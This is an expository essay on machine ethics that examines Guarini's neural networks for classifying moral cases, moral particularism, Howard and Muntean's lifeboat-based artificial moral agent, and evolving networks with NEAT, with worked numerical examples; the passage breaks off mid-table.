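The tanh function smoothly maps any number to a value between −1 and 1. Suppose training has given "kills" an input of −1.5 and "freedom from an imposed burden results" an input of 0.6, and the names have no effect.

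| Phrase | Input from the phrase | Stored value | Sum | New hidden value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jill | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| kills | −1.5 | 0 | −1.5 | −0.91 |
| Jack | 0 | −0.91 | −0.91 | −0.72 |
| freedom from an imposed burden results | 0.6 | −0.72 | −0.12 | −0.12 |

The final value is negative, so the verdict is "impermissible". If "allows to die" has an input of −0.4, the same four steps give 0, −0.38, −0.36 and 0.23, and the verdict is "permissible". The last phrase is the same in both cases, but the value carried over from the previous step is different. In Guarini's network, 24 hidden values change at every step, and a second set of weights turns the final pattern into a verdict.

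The memory fades a little with each phrase, so order matters. If the miniature network receives the consequence first and the killing afterwards, its final value is −0.64 instead of −0.12. Guarini's 2013 cases always list agent, action, victim, motives and consequences in that order, which hides this effect. *Order Effects, Moral Cognition, and Intelligence* (Guarini and Benko, 2016) compared a network that was subject to order effects with one that wasn't. The first had advantages in learning and in tolerating noise, so a fault in moral judgement may come from a mechanism that is useful in other ways.

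### Training and results

Guarini trained networks in two ways. In "straight" training, the target output is 0 until the network has received the whole case. In "subcase" training, the network also gets targets for parts of the case as they arrive. For a killing in revenge that saves many innocents, for example, there might be one target after the motive and another after the consequence. Subcase training was always faster, and it succeeded with some networks that straight training could not train at all. But it also supplies more verdicts than there are cases, which helps the network learn what each phrase contributes.

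The first networks were trained on very small data sets. *Artificial Moral Agents (AMAs)* (Wallach 2007) reports that Guarini's introductory experiment used 22 training cases and 38 further cases, and that the network was "relatively good" at classifying them, which is too vague to compare with guessing. The 2013 network had 59 training cases and 267 test cases, and Guarini reports how it classified particular groups of them rather than its overall accuracy. The clearest results are for cases involving freedom from an imposed burden. The training set contained four such cases in which somebody killed and four in which somebody allowed a death, and the test set contained 33 of each. In the test set, the network classified all the killings as impermissible and all the cases of allowing to die as permissible.

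Wallach also mentions that a network could become biased towards one sex if its training cases did not show Jack and Jill performing exactly the same actions. A designer can remove this bias by adding a copy of each case with the names swapped, since the names are irrelevant.

### Revising a verdict

Thomson's argument is meant to change people's minds. Suppose a man thinks that you may disconnect the violinist but that abortion after rape is wrong. He comes to think that the only difference between the two cases is that one involves killing and the other letting someone die. If he decides that this difference does not justify different verdicts here, he has to give up one of his verdicts.

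To do this, he must identify the feature that differs and ask how much it matters, and considering other cases with that feature helps. A network that receives one case and returns one label has no step for doing any of this. Its trainer could change the label and retrain it, but then the trainer would be doing the revising. Wallach reports that the early network could not derive a principle or give a rationale for its verdicts, and that Guarini considered this ability essential for more developed moral agents.

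In his later work, Guarini looked for the beginnings of revision inside the network. The final values of the 24 hidden units make each case a point in a 24-dimensional space, much like Churchland's maps. To visualise this space, he used principal component analysis, a statistical method that finds the directions in which the points vary most. He then drew each of the 326 cases as a coloured cone whose position, size, orientation and colours represented its values along the top 14 directions. Permissible and impermissible cases separated neatly along the first direction.

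To measure how similar a case is to a whole group, he used the Mahalanobis distance, which allows for how widely the group is scattered:

distance = √((x − m)ᵀ S⁻¹ (x − m))

Here x is the case, m is the average of the group, and S is the group's covariance matrix, which describes how much its members vary and which values vary together. In one dimension, the formula gives the number of standard deviations between the case and the group's average. Suppose a case lies at 6 on some scale, permissible cases average 0 with a standard deviation of 5, and impermissible cases average 10 with a standard deviation of 1. The case is closer to the impermissible average in straight-line distance, but it lies 1.2 standard deviations from the permissible average and 4 from the impermissible one.

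Guarini applied Mahalanobis distance to a case that stands for the abortion of a very difficult pregnancy after rape. In this case, Jill kills Jack to free herself from an imposed burden, which spares her nine months in bed and an invasion of privacy. The network classified the killing as impermissible, as it was trained to do, even though the case was closer to the permissible cases by this measure. The network therefore did not simply give each case the verdict of the nearest prototype. Guarini attributes this to the network's two sets of weights. Freedom from the burden outweighs killing in the weights leading to the hidden units, but the reverse is true in those leading to the output.

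Guarini suggests that people with a similar mismatch may be more open to Thomson's argument. They would have an intuition that the two cases are alike, without conscious access to what produced it. On reflection, they would then see that it is incoherent to treat similar cases differently without citing a relevant difference. The classifier supplies at most the intuition, and Guarini leaves the reflection to another process he has not built. Even the intuition depends on how closeness is measured. The permissible cases may be more widely scattered than the impermissible ones, which would make an outlying case count as closer to the permissible group. Guarini grants that other measures could give different results and says nothing essential depends on this one.

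### Principles that allow exceptions

If "killing is wrong" is an exceptionless principle, then we can deduce that Jack acted wrongly from the fact that he killed Jill, whatever else we learn about the case. If it is a contributory principle, killing counts against an action, but other features may outweigh it. Killing always counts by the same amount on the strong version of a contributory principle, while on the weak version, which Guarini uses, it always counts against an action but the amount can vary.

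He thinks weak contributory principles describe what his network learned. He had not trained it on bare cases such as "Jack kills Jill", but it classified them as impermissible. In another test, he replaced the action with a placeholder, a pattern of numbers the network had never received. When Jill did this placeholder action to Jack and freedom from an imposed burden resulted, the output was "permissible". So killing seems to count towards a verdict of "impermissible" and freedom from an imposed burden towards "permissible". The second test does not completely isolate the effect of freedom, because the unfamiliar pattern is still an input and will have some effect on the hidden units.

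A defender of holism could reply that the two features push in opposite directions only when they occur separately. Together they might form an indivisible whole, killing-to-be-free, that counts against the action. Guarini answers that this does not explain how the cases are arranged. Cases with more features such as revenge or the suffering of innocents generally lie further towards the impermissible end of the first direction, and cases with more features such as self-defence lie further towards the other end. If killing-to-be-free were an indivisible whole, it would be puzzling that it lies closer to the permissible cases than killing for money does.

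These results only partly support particularism. They support it because the network sorts cases without an exceptionless principle, and nobody gave it any moral principle. But they count against Dancy's version, which also rejects contributory principles. Howard and Muntean draw a similar lesson from the 2006 paper. They think it counts somewhat against particularism but also shows that the view is stronger than it seems, and they note that Guarini gives contributory principles a central role in reclassification.

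The particularist can still object that a regularity in a network's weights is not a principle the network consults. Guarini accepts this distinction. He calls the standards "implicit" in the weights and says they become explicit only if another system extracts and represents them. A cautious particularist, who denies only that good judgement depends on having principles, can therefore accept most of his findings.

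### How much does a reason depend on the rest of the case?

Guarini's larger claim in the 2013 paper is that moral reasons are "nonlocal". To know what a feature contributes to a verdict, we have to look at other features of the case as well. He thinks nonlocality comes in degrees and that accepting some of it does not commit us to holism. Here is how the main positions would treat killing:

| Position | What killing contributes |
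|---|---|
| Atomism | The same amount against every action |
| Weak contributory principle | Something against an action, by an amount that varies, provided that certain conditions hold |
| Moderate holism (Dancy's view) | Something against an action by default, but the context can cancel or reverse this |
| Extreme holism | A reason for or against only within a particular case, with no default |
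| "Ultra" holism | Nothing of its own, because only the whole case counts |

The second position differs from atomism in allowing two kinds of dependence. Some features change how much a reason counts. Planning makes a killing worse if a bank robber plans to shoot tellers who don't resist, but Guarini suggests that it may make a killing less bad in a just war, where careful planning can keep the violence under control. Other features determine whether a reason counts at all. A promise to meet a friend may not count against staying at home if you are too ill to leave.

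Dancy uses conditions like this to attack a common test of contributory principles, which asks what a feature would contribute if it were the only relevant one. If we must ignore everything else, including whether you can keep the promise, the question has no answer. Guarini changes the test so that we set aside the other reasons for and against the action, such as lying or saving a life, but keep the conditions that allow the promise to count. He acknowledges that this works only if the two groups don't overlap. If saving a life both favours an action and stops a promise from counting, we can't both set it aside and keep it.

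He objects that extreme and ultra holism make learning impossible. Suppose someone has learned verdicts on lying for money and on breaking a promise to save a life, and must now judge a lie that saves a life. If a feature's contribution in one case implied nothing about its contribution in another, neither verdict would help her. She would need to store a separate verdict for every combination of features, which is a serious problem for any theory on which moral learning means generalising from cases.

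This is not a problem for moderate holism, because a reason that changes direction can still be learned if the changes follow a pattern, as they did for the jokes at dinners and funerals in the first section.

Guarini argues against moderate holism with an old puzzle about a cave. A large man is stuck in the only exit, and the people behind him will die unless they get out. In the first version, they can escape only by killing him. In the second, they must wound him gravely, and in the third, they need only ask him to make an effort. The first version is morally more similar to the second than to the third. If saving many lives cancelled the weight of killing, nothing would count against killing him, and it should be about as innocent as asking him to move. So killing must still count against the action, even if the lives saved outweigh it.

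The argument is convincing about the cave, but a moderate holist has to show only that some reasons change direction in some cases, and the joke at the funeral is still a good candidate. Guarini also targets a narrower claim, Dancy's view that a default reason needs explaining only when it fails to count in its usual way. But people who think that killing has lost its weight in the cave need an explanation of why it still counts as usual.

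In *Particularism, Analogy, and Moral Cognition*, Guarini had already doubted that Dancy's view could explain why similarity comes in degrees. His own position requires that principles be "surveyable", or short enough to use as premises when we reason about what to do. He also considers a position between generalism and particularism. Mathematical analysis might show that some features tend strongly in one direction and are needed to master moral cases, even though no usable list in ordinary language could state their exceptions. Moral knowledge would then be general, as generalists hold, but we couldn't write it down, as particularists hold. Guarini does not claim to have shown this, and he sees no reason to believe it of his small network.

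### Would a simple rule do as well?

The single unit from the first section, which has no hidden layer and no memory, can reproduce all the verdicts on Jack and Jill described so far. One set of weights that works is:

| Feature | Weight |
|---|---|
| Killing | −4 |
| Allowing to die | −1 |
| Revenge or making money | −3 |
| Self-defence, defending the innocent or saving innocent lives | 5 each |
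| Freedom from an imposed burden | 2 |
| Being spared months in bed, or an invasion of privacy | 0.5 each |

An action is permissible if the sum is at least 0. Killing to be free of a burden gives −4 + 2 = −2, and allowing someone to die with the same result gives −1 + 2 = 1. The difficult pregnancy gives −4 + 2 + 0.5 + 0.5 = −1, so this rule also classifies it as impermissible. An even simpler rule, that killing is impermissible and allowing to die is permissible, covers the 66 test cases about imposed burdens, which make up about a quarter of the test set.

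This matters for the argument about nonlocality because each feature in the table always contributes the same amount, as atomism holds. The verdicts therefore give no evidence that the weight of a reason varies from case to case. That evidence comes from the hidden units and depends on a debatable measure of similarity. Some of the other cases may not fit any fixed set of weights. Training a single unit on the same 59 cases and comparing its score on the 267 test cases with the network's would test this.

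If every context unit feeds every hidden unit, as is usual in such networks, the classifier has 192 + 576 + 24 = 792 weights, not counting thresholds, to fit to 59 cases and their parts. It could have fitted the training labels in many ways, so its success on the 66 new cases is some evidence that it learned more than those labels. But the new cases recombine the same few motives and consequences, so they do not test how the network would handle a moral consideration absent from its training.

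The labels also limit what the experiment can show about particularism. Guarini supplied them, and in the cases he describes, killing always counts against an action and saving innocents always counts in its favour. A network trained on such labels should be expected to learn contributory principles, whether or not real moral reasons follow such principles. A fairer test would include a feature that counts for or against an action depending on the case, as funniness does, and check whether the network could still classify new cases that contain it.

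Guarini himself raises the problem that the descriptions leave out features that make cases morally alike. Rape and slavery both violate a person's autonomy, but a network that receives only "Jack rapes Jill" and "Huey enslaves Dewey" is given no shared feature. A second system could add "violates autonomy" to the descriptions, but the classifier would then need training on cases that contain the new phrase. Retraining on a whole set of cases takes time, whereas a person who learns a new moral concept may suddenly see familiar cases differently. Guarini suggests that a few extra training cases might sometimes be enough, but stresses that he is very uncertain.

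## What did Howard and Muntean build, and on what moral data?

Howard and Muntean kept Guarini's basic arrangement, in which a network receives a coded case and returns a verdict. Each of their cases is a row of numbers about what a person did in a lifeboat, whereas Guarini used phrases about Jack and Jill. *A minimalist model of the artificial autonomous moral agent (AAMA)* also allows a third verdict, so an action can be right, wrong or neutral.

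In the lifeboat experiment, a human actor called H lets people into the boat or forces them out, and the artificial agent labels what H did. Howard and Muntean want an agent with dispositions of its own, but this experiment tests only how the agent judges someone else's actions.

### From a case to a label

The model treats moral cognition as a function, which can be written like this:

label = M(facts, action, consequences, intention)

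The facts are the situation before H acted, such as the number of people in the boat. The action is what H did, the consequences are what followed, and the intention is what H was trying to achieve. M stands for whatever leads from these four to a verdict, and the network has to learn M from labelled cases.

The four inputs do not favour virtue ethics over its rivals. If the people who label the cases care only about how many survive, a network can match their labels while giving the intention no weight. It can also learn to give the action a large weight and the number of survivors none, if the labellers think that forcing someone overboard is always wrong. This fits the 2016 paper's claim to make minimal ethical assumptions.

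Because M is a function, the network must give the same verdict to any two cases with identical inputs, as with the runaway train and the man on the bridge. Suppose two sailors each force one passenger out of an overloaded boat, one choosing by lot and the other choosing a man he dislikes. The network must give both sailors the same verdict unless the inputs record how they chose.

### A lifeboat in numbers

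The lifeboat comes from the ecologist Garrett Hardin, who used it in 1974 as a metaphor for rich countries in a poor world. His boat held fifty people and had room for ten more, while a hundred others swam around it. Hardin argued that the people in the boat should admit nobody and keep the ten places as a safety margin. Howard and Muntean simplified the lifeboat into a source of cases that a network can process, which is practical because so much about a boat can be counted.

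Slides from their 2015 talk show the coding. Ten variables describe the facts of a case. The boat's limited capacity restricts what H can do. One number describes the action: +m means H admits m people to the boat, −n means H forces n people overboard, and 0 means H does neither. Another column records whether H intends to save people or to gain from a bribe.

The three cases below illustrate this coding. They are invented, with three facts instead of ten, and do not come from the authors' data.

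| Capacity | People in the boat | People in the water | Action | Intention | Label |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 4 | 1 | +1 | save people | right |
| 6 | 4 | 1 | +1 | gain from a bribe | wrong |
| 6 | 4 | 1 | −5 | save people | neutral |

In the first two rows, H pulls the same swimmer into the same boat and the same five people survive, but H's intention is different. A consequentialist might reject the label "wrong" for the second row and say that H did the right thing for a bad reason. Someone who labels it "wrong" is judging H as well as the rescue, which is closer to what a virtue ethicist wants. The third row is impossible, because H would have to force five people out of a boat with only four people in it, and Howard and Muntean count impossible cases as neutral.

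This table has no separate column for consequences because they can be worked out by simple arithmetic. Four people in the boat plus one makes five, which is within the capacity of six. A more realistic case would need that column, because H might admit someone who later dies of cold, or who turns out to be the only person who can navigate.

Even with this small set of variables, the network has to generalise. If each of the ten facts had only two possible values, there would be 2¹⁰ = 1,024 combinations. With three kinds of action and two intentions, that makes 6,144 cases.

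### What the columns leave out

Howard and Muntean use the intention column to flag cases in which H takes a bribe, has a personal interest in saving a specific person, or wants the passengers' possessions and disregards their lives. These motives are very different. A sailor who makes sure that his own daughter gets a place has a personal interest, but many people would think worse of him if he treated her like any other swimmer. A sailor who sells the place to the highest bidder is corrupt. If one number stands for both motives, a network can't learn to excuse the first sailor and condemn the second.

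Mixed motives are also hard to code. Suppose a sailor would have rescued the swimmer anyway but accepts her gold watch when she offers it. A column with only two values can't record both motives, so whoever codes the case must decide which was the real one.

The action column has a similar limitation. In 1842, a Philadelphia court convicted the sailor Alexander Holmes of manslaughter for helping to throw passengers out of an overcrowded lifeboat after the *William Brown* sank. The judge told the jury that sailors who weren't needed to work the boat should have been sacrificed before any passengers, and that people with an equal claim to stay should have drawn lots. His reasoning depended on who went overboard and how the crew chose them, but the code −n records only the number of people. More columns could record their roles and the method of selection, but somebody would first have to realise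 that these mattered, as the judge did when he heard the evidence.

### Impossible cases

One could defend the convention about impossible cases with the principle that "ought" implies "can". If H cannot admit three swimmers, H does nothing wrong by leaving them out. Howard and Muntean give a similar reason, that a factually impossible situation leaves the agent with no options.

However, the convention gives the label "neutral" two unrelated meanings. An action can be neutral because it is morally indifferent, such as moving to another seat in a half-empty boat, or because it is impossible, such as H forcing out more people than are in the boat or admitting more than are in the water. A network needs no moral knowledge to learn the second meaning.

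This could make a network's score misleading. For example, if a boat has room for four, with zero to four passengers aboard and zero to four people in the water, and the action ranges from −4 to +4, there are 5 × 5 × 9 = 225 combinations. If H can't exceed the boat's capacity, only 105 are possible, and the other 120 are neutral by convention. A program that always answered "neutral" would be right in at least 53% of the combinations without distinguishing rescue from murder. A handwritten data set may contain far fewer impossible cases, but a single accuracy figure would be hard to interpret without knowing how many.

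A designer can avoid this problem by using ordinary rules for the arithmetic. Howard and Muntean mention that a rule-based system could express the constraints among the inputs as equalities and inequalities. Such a system could remove the impossible cases first, so the network would be trained and scored only on cases that require moral judgement.

The convention also discards information that matters for character. Suppose H takes money to get a rich man into the boat and tries to force someone out to make room, but that person has already drowned. H could not have succeeded, but he is still greedy and ruthless, and anyone who knew about the attempt would stop trusting him. His attempt isn't neutral just because he wasn't obliged to do the impossible. To represent this case, the model would need to distinguish what H tried to do from what he did.

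### A reason that changes direction

In one respect, the lifeboat tests particularism better than Guarini's cases do. In the examples he describes, killing always counts against an action, and a single unit with fixed weights can reproduce his verdicts. In a lifeboat, admitting another person saves a life if there is room but may drown everyone if there isn't.

These invented cases show the difference. In each, one person is in the water and H intends to save lives.

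| Free places | Action | Label |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | +1 | right |
| 2 | 0 | wrong |
| 0 | +1 | wrong |
| 0 | 0 | right |

As with the jokes at dinners and funerals, no single unit can separate the right actions from the wrong ones, but a network with a hidden layer can. This is still true if overfilling the boat counts as impossible and therefore neutral, because the network still has to separate "right" from everything else.

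Howard and Muntean distinguish single-layer from multi-layer networks and connect the idea of a fragmented space with the mathematical concept of separability. In the example, the space of cases is fragmented in that the right actions lie in two opposite corners, and no straight line separates them from the wrong ones.

If Howard and Muntean's data include such cases, and a network classified new ones correctly, it would have learned that the same reason can count for an action in one case and against it in another. Guarini's experiment did not test this. A generalist would reply that a short principle covers all four cases: let people in as long as the boat can carry them. So the example shows that a single fixed weight for each feature is not enough, but not that morality has no principles.

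### What Howard and Muntean reported

Howard and Muntean trained the networks by supervised learning, in which every training case has a label, as Guarini did. They left out unsupervised learning (finding patterns without labels), reinforcement learning (learning from rewards) and deep learning, though they considered them equally promising. Supervised learning suits an agent that reads patterns in human behaviour, but it also means that the agent's verdicts have no consequences for it. The agent can't learn that a boat sank because H admitted one swimmer too many unless somebody has put this into the data.

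It therefore matters where the labels came from. According to *A minimalist model of the artificial autonomous moral agent (AAMA)*, the moral data describe the typical behaviour of humans. But a record of what people typically do doesn't label any action right or wrong. If most sailors in trouble looked after themselves first, the record would show that this was common, and somebody would still have to decide whether it was right. Treating typical behaviour as right would teach the agent to approve of whatever most sailors do. If Howard and Muntean or a panel judged each action instead, the agent learned from their judgements and not simply from behaviour.

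In the 2016 paper, Howard and Muntean are also cautious about new situations, writing that the agent is "supposedly" able to predict behaviour in them that is consistent with its training set.

Howard and Muntean offered their data and MATLAB code on request, so others could in principle check their work. Stenseke reviewed the project before building his own virtuous agents and found that several crucial details of the implementation were missing. He calls the results fragmentary and says they come from an experiment in which neural networks learn to identify anomalies in moral data. He also found it unclear how to use the proposed agents in moral environments, beyond the kind of classification that Guarini had already explored.

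Stenseke's complaint is understandable, though he had a rival model to present. Neither his review nor the chapter's abstract and notes give the number of cases, the size of the networks, their accuracy, any results on held-out cases, or the source of the labels. Without these details, readers can't tell whether the networks learned something general about lifeboats or only fitted their training cases.

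Howard and Muntean could reply that their chapter is mainly a philosophical argument, with the lifeboat as an illustration. In the abstract, they describe the example and the extension to NEAT as "briefly assessed". This defence is fair, but it means that the lifeboat adds little support to the argument. It was already clear that a neural network could learn to sort coded cases, since Guarini's had done so a decade earlier.

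### Case 14

In the most interesting result in the slides, the best networks all gave case 14 a label different from the one in the data. Howard and Muntean then changed the case's label to "wrong". They conjectured that good networks can detect inconsistent moral data.

The conjecture would be important if true. A network normally inherits its labellers' mistakes, but one that could find them would help its trainers correct themselves. It would also contribute to moral revision, which Guarini's networks could not carry out, by identifying which verdict to reconsider. The trainers would still have to decide what to do about the case.

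The method is sensible for ordinary data. Since the 1990s, machine-learning researchers have looked for labeling mistakes by finding where trained classifiers disagree with the labels. If every good classifier of animal photographs labels a picture "dog" but it is labeled "cat" in the data set, the picture is worth checking again, and a person can usually see which label is right. Case 14 has no such independent check unless people can judge it without relying on either the networks or the original label.

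Data can also be inconsistent in a strict sense. Suppose three cases have the same numbers in every column, but two are labeled "wrong" and the third is labeled "right". A network computes a function, so it must give all three the same label, and it will agree with the data most often by choosing "wrong". Every well-trained network will therefore disagree with the third label, even if that label is the only correct one. The networks' agreement would show that the labels conflict, but not which of them to change.

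If no other case has the same inputs as case 14, a large enough network could have reproduced its label, because such a network can fit any set of labels in which identical inputs never have different labels. The best networks failed to do so, perhaps because they were too small or their training stopped too early. A smaller network is more likely to learn the broad pattern and miss the exceptions. This is often an advantage, because some exceptions are errors, but the network can miss correct exceptions in the same way.

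### Did the networks find an error or share a bias?

The agreement among the networks rules out coincidence. If ten networks each had an independent one in ten chance of missing a case, the chance that all ten would miss it would be one in ten billion. But the networks were not independent. They were trained on the same cases, with the same columns and the same standard of success, so they could easily make the same mistake. Their agreement is therefore as consistent with a shared bias as with a mistaken label.

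Networks might come to share a bias in the following way. Suppose a data set contains twelve cases in which H forces someone overboard, and eleven of them are cruel or corrupt. In the twelfth, the passenger is holding a lit flare over a leaking can of petrol and will not put it down, so the labeller decides that H was right. The data set has no column for the flare. Every good network therefore learns that forcing people overboard is wrong and misclassifies the twelfth case. Changing that case's label to "wrong" would make the data more uniform but remove the only case that required practical wisdom.

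A more troubling example comes from a society that keeps slaves. Its people label helping a slave escape "wrong" in ninety-nine cases out of a hundred, and one dissenter labels the remaining case "right". A network trained on these data will almost certainly classify the dissenter's case as wrong, and anyone who followed the procedure used for case 14 would then change the only morally sound label. Checking labels for consistency with one another cannot show that most of them are mistaken.

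Howard and Muntean have a further reason to be careful about revising a label that looks odd, because they are sympathetic to moral particularism. A generalist can suspect an odd verdict because it breaks a principle, but a particularist thinks a sound verdict may fit no principle at all, and so needs to look again at the case itself instead of relying on the general pattern. Revising the label can still be reasonable. People often give up a verdict about one case because it fits badly with others they are sure of, though sometimes they keep it and change their minds about the others. Philosophers call the result of many such adjustments "reflective equilibrium".

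Changing the label also makes the networks look better without improving them. If a network agreed with nineteen of twenty labels, its accuracy would be 95%. Changing the remaining label to match the network's output would raise that to 100%. To avoid overstating accuracy, a researcher should report the score under both the original and the new label, and should test the network on cases that played no part in the change.

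A more transparent program, such as a decision tree, would make it easier to find out what happened. Their 2016 paper appeared in *Ethical and Moral Considerations in Non-Human Agents*, a proceedings volume from the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI) that also includes a paper by Oliver Bendel on annotated decision trees for simple moral machines. A decision tree reaches its verdict through a series of explicit questions, such as whether the boat is full. If its verdict differed from a label, its designer could go through the questions and find the one responsible. A network's verdict depends on all its weights together, so its designer usually has to run further experiments to find the cause.

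### How to test the conjecture

Researchers could test whether networks can find mistaken labels by planting some. They could start with 200 lifeboat cases on which a panel of people firmly agree. They would then reverse the labels of ten ordinary cases without telling whoever trains the networks. To ensure that each network judges only cases it wasn't trained on, they could divide the cases into five groups of forty, train networks on four groups and test them on the fifth, and repeat this until every group had served as the test.

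Planted errors alone would not separate the two explanations, since a network that rejects every unusual label would also reject the planted ones. The 200 cases should therefore include ten genuine exceptions, with labels that are unusual but that the panel considers clearly correct. A case counts as flagged if all the best networks disagree with its label. Here are two possible outcomes, with made-up numbers:

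| Outcome | Planted errors flagged (of 10) | True exceptions flagged (of 10) | Other cases flagged (of 180) |
|---|---|---|---|
| The networks find errors | 8 | 1 | 2 |
| The networks reject whatever is unusual | 8 | 8 | 2 |

The networks find eight planted errors in both outcomes. In the first, they flag eleven cases in total, so checking every flag would be worthwhile for a trainer. In the second, they flag eighteen, and a trainer who changed every flagged label would fix eight mistakes but reverse ten correct exceptions. The planted errors should also include some that a thoughtful person might make, because a randomly reversed label is often absurd and too easy to find.

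The experiment would show how far to trust such flags in general, but not whether the new label of case 14 is correct. To check that label, researchers would need new verdicts from people who know neither the original label nor what the networks did. The researchers should mix case 14 with other cases so that it doesn't stand out. One group should read the full story of what happened in the boat, and another should receive only the information in the columns.

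If both groups say that H acted wrongly, the original label was probably a mistake, as Howard and Muntean thought. If only the group with the columns says so, the coding left out something that matters, and the researchers should add a column and keep the label. If both groups agree with the original label, the networks shared a bias, and the researchers should try larger networks or more cases. If people disagree in both groups, the case is controversial and perhaps should not have a single label. Howard and Muntean may also have written case 14 directly as a row of numbers. Then there is no fuller story to read, and the only question is how people judge the case from its columns.

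## How would evolution turn a population of networks into a virtue?

Howard and Muntean took the networks' agreement about case 14 as a sign that its label was wrong. They also aim for agreement among networks in the second stage of their project. The first stage produces many networks trained on lifeboat cases. In the second, an evolutionary algorithm scores these networks, discards the weakest, and breeds and mutates the rest. If the resulting population consistently reaches a common decision on a set of cases, Howard and Muntean provisionally call this a "robo-virtue".

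In Stenseke's plan, the algorithm changes the networks' weights, wiring and learning functions. The result should be an agent that has "a minimal and optimal set of virtues" and solves a large enough number of problems by optimising each of them.

### Agreement as a virtue

Muntean and Howard had already proposed an evolved moral agent in 2014, called GAMA, for "Genetic(-inspired) Autonomous Moral Agent". They chose evolution partly because they consider creativity central to morality, and partly because genetic algorithms can avoid local minima. A local minimum is a set of weights that makes fewer errors than any slightly different set, although a very different set would do better. Training by small steps can get stuck there because every small change increases the errors. A population starts with many different sets of weights, and crossover makes large changes to them, so it is less likely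 to get stuck, though it still can.

They also thought that GAMA agents could be sociable, because the best moral actions would compete and the agents would desire to win. But the algorithm selects the candidates, and a candidate can get a high score without desiring anything. Even if the agents did desire to win, that would not make them sociable, just as a person who helps her neighbour in order to win a competition is not showing kindness.

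In their 2017 chapter, Howard and Muntean consider several ways to combine evolution with training. Trained networks can supply the initial population, or both methods can run on a problem at the same time. If offspring networks inherit trained weights, they also inherit what their parents learned, unlike human children, who have to practise courage themselves even if their mother is brave.

The definition of robo-virtue excludes very little. A hundred copies of one network would meet it, because they reach a common decision on every case, even if that decision is always "wrong". Selection makes the networks in a population more alike, because it keeps replacing poor candidates with the descendants of good ones. After many generations, the networks may agree mainly because they are closely related. In that case, their agreement would be even weaker evidence than the agreement about case 14.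 A harder test would be to evolve several populations that never interbreed and check whether they agree about new cases.

Attributing a virtue to a population is also odd, because an honest person is honest whether or not anyone agrees with her. Perhaps the whole population is one agent, like a jury that acts on its common verdict. But if each network is supposed to be an agent, the others' agreement is at most evidence about its character.

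A further problem is how to count virtues when the goal is a "minimal" set. If each group of cases defines one robo-virtue, the number of virtues depends on how someone sorts the cases. Cases about lifeboats and burning buildings could form two groups or one. A single large network that handled every case would have one virtue, the smallest possible number, but we would learn nothing about its character from that count.

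Most of the second stage remained a plan. Muntean and Howard described the 2014 model as "only prospective at this stage". Slides from their 2015 talk mention partial results, and the 2017 abstract promises only a brief assessment of the extension to NEAT. Stenseke's review of the project mentions no completed evolutionary run.

### How NEAT evolves wiring

The computer scientists Kenneth Stanley and Risto Miikkulainen introduced NEAT in 2002, in *Evolving Neural Networks through Augmenting Topologies*. NEAT solves a problem with crossover that arises once networks have hidden units. The earlier network that accepts jokes at dinners and sober remarks at funerals has one hidden unit for each. Another network might have the same two units in the opposite order. Both work, but if crossover takes the first unit from one parent and the second from the other, the child gets two units that do the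 same job and none that does the other.

NEAT avoids this by recording where each connection came from. A network's genome is a list of its connections. Each entry, or gene, gives the two units the connection joins, its weight, whether it is on or off, and an "innovation number". When a mutation creates a new connection, that connection gets the next unused number, and all descendants that inherit it keep the number. If the same mutation happens twice in one generation, both copies get the same number. Crossover can then match genes by number, wherever they appear in the list.

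The search begins with minimal networks, whose inputs connect directly to the output. Mutations change weights, add a connection between two existing units, or insert a new unit into an existing connection. To insert a unit, NEAT turns off the old connection and adds one into the new unit, with a weight of 1, and one out of it, with the old weight. These weights are chosen so that the change disturbs the network as little as possible.

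The following example applies this to jokes and funerals. Every unit has a threshold of 1, and the weights are made up.

| Innovation number | Connection | Parent X | Parent Y | Child |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | funny → output | 1.0 (off) | 1.2 | 1.2 |
| 2 | funeral → output | 1.0 | 0.8 (off) | 1.0 |
| 3 | funny → hidden unit H | 0.6 | none | 0.6 |
| 4 | H → output | −2.0 | none | −2.0 |
| 5 | funeral → H | 0.6 | none | 0.6 |
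| 6 | funeral → hidden unit K | none | 1.0 | none |
| 7 | K → output | none | 0.8 | none |

Parent X wrongly rejects the joke at dinner and gets the other three remarks right. Parent Y gets only two right, because it rejects the sober remark at the funeral and accepts the joke there. For each gene that both parents have, the child inherits one parent's version at random. It inherits the remaining genes only from the fitter parent, X, so it gets genes 3, 4 and 5 but not 6 and 7.

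The child gets all four remarks right. Its output unit receives 1.2 for a joke at dinner and 1.0 for a sober remark at a funeral, so it accepts both. A joke at a funeral also activates H, because 0.6 + 0.6 = 1.2, and the output unit then receives 1.2 + 1.0 − 2.0 = 0.2, which is too little to accept the joke. Producing this child takes luck, because NEAT usually leaves a connection off if it was off in either parent, but the search needs only one such child among many.

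New wiring often makes a network worse until further mutations have adjusted its weights. To keep such networks from dying out at once, NEAT divides the population into species and breeds mostly within them. It measures how different two genomes are by their compatibility distance:

δ = c₁E/N + c₂D/N + c₃W̄

E is the number of excess genes, whose innovation numbers are higher than any in the other genome. D is the number of disjoint genes, which also have no match but fall within the other genome's range. N is the number of genes in the larger genome, and W̄ is the average difference in weight between matching genes. The designer sets how much each part counts with c₁, c₂ and c₃.

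In the example, genes 6 and 7 are excess, genes 3, 4 and 5 are disjoint, and N is 5. For each of the two matching genes, the parents' weights differ by 0.2. If c₁ and c₂ are 1 and c₃ is 0.4, the distance is 2/5 + 3/5 + 0.4 × 0.2 = 1.08. If the threshold is 1.5, the parents belong to the same species.

Networks in the same species share their fitness. NEAT divides each network's score by the number of networks in its species and gives each species offspring in proportion to the total of these adjusted scores. Suppose one species has forty networks with an average score of 0.9, and another has five with an average of 0.75. Their adjusted totals are 0.9 and 0.75, so in a new generation of forty-five, the large species gets about twenty-five places and the small one about twenty. If NEAT used the unadjusted totals, the small species would get only about four.

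For Howard and Muntean, an advantage of having several species is that the population is less likely to end up as a hundred near-copies. Agreement among networks with different wiring would mean more than agreement among near-copies. But NEAT separates species by their wiring and weights, not by their verdicts, and two species that learned from the same biased labels may well share the bias.

NEAT also fits awkwardly with a plan that starts from trained networks. It begins with minimal networks so that added units are kept only if they are useful. Separately trained networks have no shared history for innovation numbers to record, so crossover between them brings back the original problem of units in different orders. Howard and Muntean could start the evolution from scratch, but that would lose the work of the first stage. They could instead train a single network and evolve variants of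 it, but the population would then start with very little variety.

### Choosing what counts as fit

The designer has to give NEAT a criterion for selecting which networks reproduce. Stanley and Miikkulainen tested it on tasks such as balancing poles on a moving cart, where a network can score higher the longer it keeps the poles up. Moral excellence can't be timed this way, so the designer of a virtuous machine has to choose what to measure.

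Suppose that there are twenty labelled cases and two candidate networks:

| | Network A | Network B |
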